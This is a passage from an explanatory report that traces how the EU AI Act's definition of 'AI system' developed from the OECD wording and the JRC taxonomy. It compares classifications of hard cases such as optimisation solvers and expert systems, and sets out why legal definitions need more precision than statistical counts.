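The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nearly 14 months after the first edition of the JRC report. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) sets out the evidence for the proposal. On the second page, it calls the precise definition of AI "highly contested", and in a footnote it refers readers to the JRC report for an analysis of the available definitions.

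The footnote also announced the second edition, which was to cover 37 policy and institutional reports, eight more than the first. The JRC did not publish that edition until October, so the staff evidently knew about it while it was still in progress. But at this point they used the report only as a survey, and took their own definition from elsewhere.

The AI Act's definition is based on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives", can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" affecting real or virtual environments, and operates with varying levels of autonomy.

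The European Commission preferred the OECD definition because it was "technology neutral and future proof". A definition tied to one technology, such as machine learning, could distort competition between technologies and soon become outdated. The OECD definition was also broad enough to cover the uses that worried the Commission and would make the EU's rules compatible with those of its main trading partners.

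The staff's only change was that an AI system would "generate output such as" predictions, recommendations or decisions, instead of making them. The words "such as" turned a closed list into examples, so that the definition would also cover deepfakes and other generated content.

### Annex I and the taxonomy

The staff wrote that the law would use this adapted wording, but the proposal published the same day used different wording. It defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the techniques listed in Annex I, and named "content" as an output. The staff had mentioned such a list as a possible addition that would give companies legal certainty. The table compares the JRC taxonomy with Annex I, as quoted in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024).

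| Annex I of the 2021 proposal | Closest domain in the JRC taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning | Learning |
| Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems | Reasoning |
| Search and optimisation methods | Planning |
| Statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation (updating probabilities as evidence comes in) | No separate domain |
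| No counterpart | Communication; perception; all three transversal domains |

Three of the five core domains have a close match in Annex I, and a common source is a more likely explanation than borrowing. The JRC had taken the core of its taxonomy from the HLEG, whose work the Commission's lawyers also knew well. Trincado Castán found the basic division between logic-based and data-driven AI in frameworks from the OECD, the HLEG and the United Nations. Two people dividing up the field independently could easily have arrived at these three headings.

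The differences between the JRC's taxonomy and Annex I are also evidence that Annex I was not copied from it. The taxonomy's core domains represent goals of AI research, such as understanding language, while Annex I lists techniques. A face recognition program belongs under perception in the taxonomy, but Annex I covers it only because it was built with machine learning. Annex I also does not mention robots, although the European Commission had expected the list to include "cognitive robotics", which would have brought it closer to the taxonomy.

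The staff did not mention the taxonomy when they explained why a list of techniques might be useful, which is where one would most expect direct evidence of borrowing. Whoever drafted Annex I may still have had the Joint Research Centre's report in mind, but the documents do not show this. They do show influence in the other direction, because the Centre included the proposed legal definition in the survey for the report's second edition.

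The report and the law are also linked through Emilia Gómez, one of the report's six authors, who later wrote a paper on the Act's terminology with Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission official. *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a question published by the European Parliament, calls Mazzini the Commission's lead author of the proposal. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, also credits him with leading the drafting. His speaker biography for the European Angel Summit, *Gabriele Mazzini*, says only that he "designed and co-drafted" the proposal.

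Fernández Llorca, Gómez and colleagues (2024) compared how the Commission, the Parliament and the Council had used terms such as "AI system" and "foundation model" before the final agreement. They argued that a definition with "content" among the outputs already covers generative AI. The final Act includes that word, but so did the Commission's 2021 proposal. The paper is therefore evidence that a JRC author and a leading drafter worked together on the Act's terms, but not that the JRC report shaped the original wording.

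### How the list of techniques disappeared

Critics of Annex I mostly objected to its third group, which combined statistics, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. Almost any program uses some of these methods, so the law might have covered ordinary software. Technology companies such as Intel and IBM found the definition too broad, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch found it too narrow. Others who wanted a broader definition argued that ordinary software can do the same harm as AI. For example, wrongly refusing someone a benefit does them much the same harm whether or not the program used a neural network.

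The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position in December 2022. It deleted Annex I but named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition itself. It also introduced the idea that an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. The definition left out the third group, but Trincado Castán found that group's techniques in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law.

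The Parliament went further in June 2023 and removed all techniques from the definition. One of its committees had instead suggested limiting the definition mainly to machine learning. The Parliament stayed close to the OECD wording but replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones. For example, a self-driving car may have the explicit objective of reaching an address and the implicit objective of not hitting anyone.

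In November 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The new version combined "content" from the Commission's proposal, inference from the Council's and implicit objectives from the Parliament's. The EU followed the revised OECD text closely in its political agreement of 8 December 2023.

| Version | What it defines | Techniques named | Objectives | Must infer? | Content named as an output? |
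|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Machine-based system | None | Human-defined | No | No |
| Commission, 2021 | Software | Three groups, in Annex I | Human-defined | No | Yes |
| Council, 2022 | System | Two groups | A given set | Yes | Yes |
| Parliament, 2023 | Machine-based system | None | Explicit or implicit | No | No |
| OECD, 2023 | Machine-based system | None | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes |
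| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Machine-based system | None | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes |

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. It may or may not adapt after deployment. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs can affect the physical world or a virtual one, and the Act's examples are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

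Trincado Castán attributes the removal of the list to the wish for a law that was technologically neutral, would not age quickly and agreed with international texts. A list of techniques also gives developers a reason to switch to an unlisted one. The Commission's staff had made much the same arguments for the OECD definition in 2021, before the proposal added Annex I.

Part of the list still appears in recital 12 of the Act, which names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference. Trincado Castán reads them as examples, because the recital introduces them with the word "include". In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission calls them "AI techniques" and relies on them heavily to explain what inference means.

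The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. They changed the definition of a "safety component", among other things, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to Article 3(1).

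### Five hard cases

The JRC's method and the Act can classify the same activity differently. The best available source for the legal classification is the European Commission's guidelines, which it adopted on 29 July 2025 after approving a draft in February. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table's JRC column assumes that a company describes its work in clear AI terms where it has reason to.

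| Case | JRC operational definition | AI Act, according to the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation solver that plans delivery routes | Yes, under planning | Unclear |
| Hand-written expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes, under reasoning | Usually yes |
| Dashboard of sales totals and trends | No | No |
| AI ethics consultancy | Yes, under ethics and philosophy | No |
| Image generator | Yes, under learning | Yes |

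Optimisation solvers are the hardest case to classify. Suppose a program finds the cheapest routes for 20 delivery vans. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques, which suggests that the program is AI. But they also exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, because these do not go beyond "basic data processing". One sign that a system does only basic data processing is that people have used it for many years.

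The exclusion even covers some machine learning. In one of the Commission's examples, a satellite operator uses a learned model to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. The system falls outside the definition if it performs about as well as established methods. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a response to the February version, points out that the Commission elsewhere names the optimisation of a cost function as a possible objective of an AI system. The objection is strong because developers usually train a neural network by minimising a cost function. The Commission's distinction seems to depend on whether the system only makes a calculation faster or makes decisions in a new way, and a route planner could arguably do either.

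The guidelines also exclude a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each position with a hand-written formula. Such a program clearly fits the JRC taxonomy's subdomain for searching.

Expert systems are also hard to classify under the AI Act. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and human experts supply all the rules of a classic expert system. MYCIN, a program from 1972, for example, used doctors' knowledge to make diagnoses from blood tests. Yet the European Commission names early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI.

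The two statements can be reconciled if the distinction depends on how a program uses its rules. A program that alerts a nurse whenever a temperature passes 39 degrees only carries out an instruction, while an expert system can combine many rules to reach a conclusion about a patient its developers had not considered. But the guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different, so a manufacturer whose program has a few dozen rules would struggle to tell whether it counts as AI.

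The dashboard is easier to classify. It summarises sales in charts but does not recommend which products to promote, so the Commission excludes it from the AI Act's definition. The JRC's keyword search would normally leave out the dashboard's maker too. The legal answer is less clear if the dashboard also makes forecasts. The Commission excludes a program that predicts demand from average past sales, even if it technically counts as machine learning, because a basic statistical rule could perform as well.

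The two definitions classify different things, and the ethics consultancy is the clearest example. The JRC maps organisations and their activities, so it includes a firm that audits face recognition software for bias. The Act's definition applies to systems, so it does not cover the firm itself. Even if the firm used a chatbot to write its reports, it would only be a user of AI.

Both definitions cover the image generator, but the JRC could miss its maker if the company's description contained no keyword. The Act applies whatever words the company uses. This matters more since the 2026 amendments. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, from 2 December 2026 the amendments prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

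Linklaters wrote that the February guidelines "muddy the waters further". The criticism is fair for solvers and expert systems, and the July version still has the same problems. The guidelines are more useful for the dashboard and the image generator, where the Commission gives plain answers. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically, but the JRC needed one it could apply that way to sort thousands of company descriptions.

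### Why a count can tolerate errors that a law cannot

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who make and apply laws, assumes that there is no single correct definition of AI and that the choice depends on context. Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) sets out the requirements for a legal definition. It must cover all the cases that need regulation and no others, and it must be precise and understandable. It should also be easy to apply and flexible enough to remain usable as technology changes.

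Most of these requirements have a basis in higher law. The EU's principle of proportionality forbids rules that go further than their purpose requires, and the principle of legal certainty entitles people to know exactly what their obligations are. In a later revision of the paper, Schuett judged existing definitions of AI against the six requirements, including the OECD's from 2019 and the Commission's from 2021. As a group, they included too much, left out too much and were too vague. Flexibility was the only requirement they clearly met. Schuett also cited the JRC report, again as a collection of definitions.

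The JRC did not have to meet these standards. If 5% of the roughly 44,600 organisations in its 2021 count had nothing to do with AI, the count would include about 2,230 mistakes, but the EU's share would still be 13% if those mistakes were spread evenly across countries. Errors that stay the same from year to year also have little effect on a trend. The JRC's main problem is uneven error, such as that caused by its heavy reliance on patents, which affects China far more than Europe.

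When a regulator applies the law, its mistakes do not cancel out. A company wrongly treated as a provider of high-risk AI gains nothing if the regulator wrongly ignores another company. Trincado Castán reports estimates of the cost of complying with the Act that range from about 5,000 to 400,000 euros, and notes that their precision is disputed. Wrongly ignoring a provider can leave a person without protection against a harmful system.

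Companies may also change what they say or do to avoid a law. The JRC's keyword test meets two of Schuett's requirements, since it is precise and easy to apply, but it would fail as a legal test because a company could escape regulation by deleting "deep learning" from its website. Companies have little reason to hide their use of AI from a statistical survey and, if anything, have a reason to exaggerate it, since it may impress investors.

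Under the Act, though, a definition that covers too much does less harm than one that covers too little. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements, because most obligations depend on how people use a system. If the definition mistakenly covers a shop's stock-ordering spreadsheet, the shopkeeper will probably have nothing to do. But if it leaves out a program that scores benefit claimants, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply to the program. This is a good reason to prefer a broad legal definition, as long as the list of high-risk uses is narrow.

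Schuett would set the scope of a law by naming the techniques, applications and capabilities that cause particular risks, such as facial recognition, instead of using the term "AI". Tomic and Stimac (2025) also call their definition operational, but it is meant for regulation and separates a system's decision model, data and application. Both approaches could help a regulator decide which systems need attention, but they would not suit AI Watch, which also had to count the people whose work on AI poses no particular risk.
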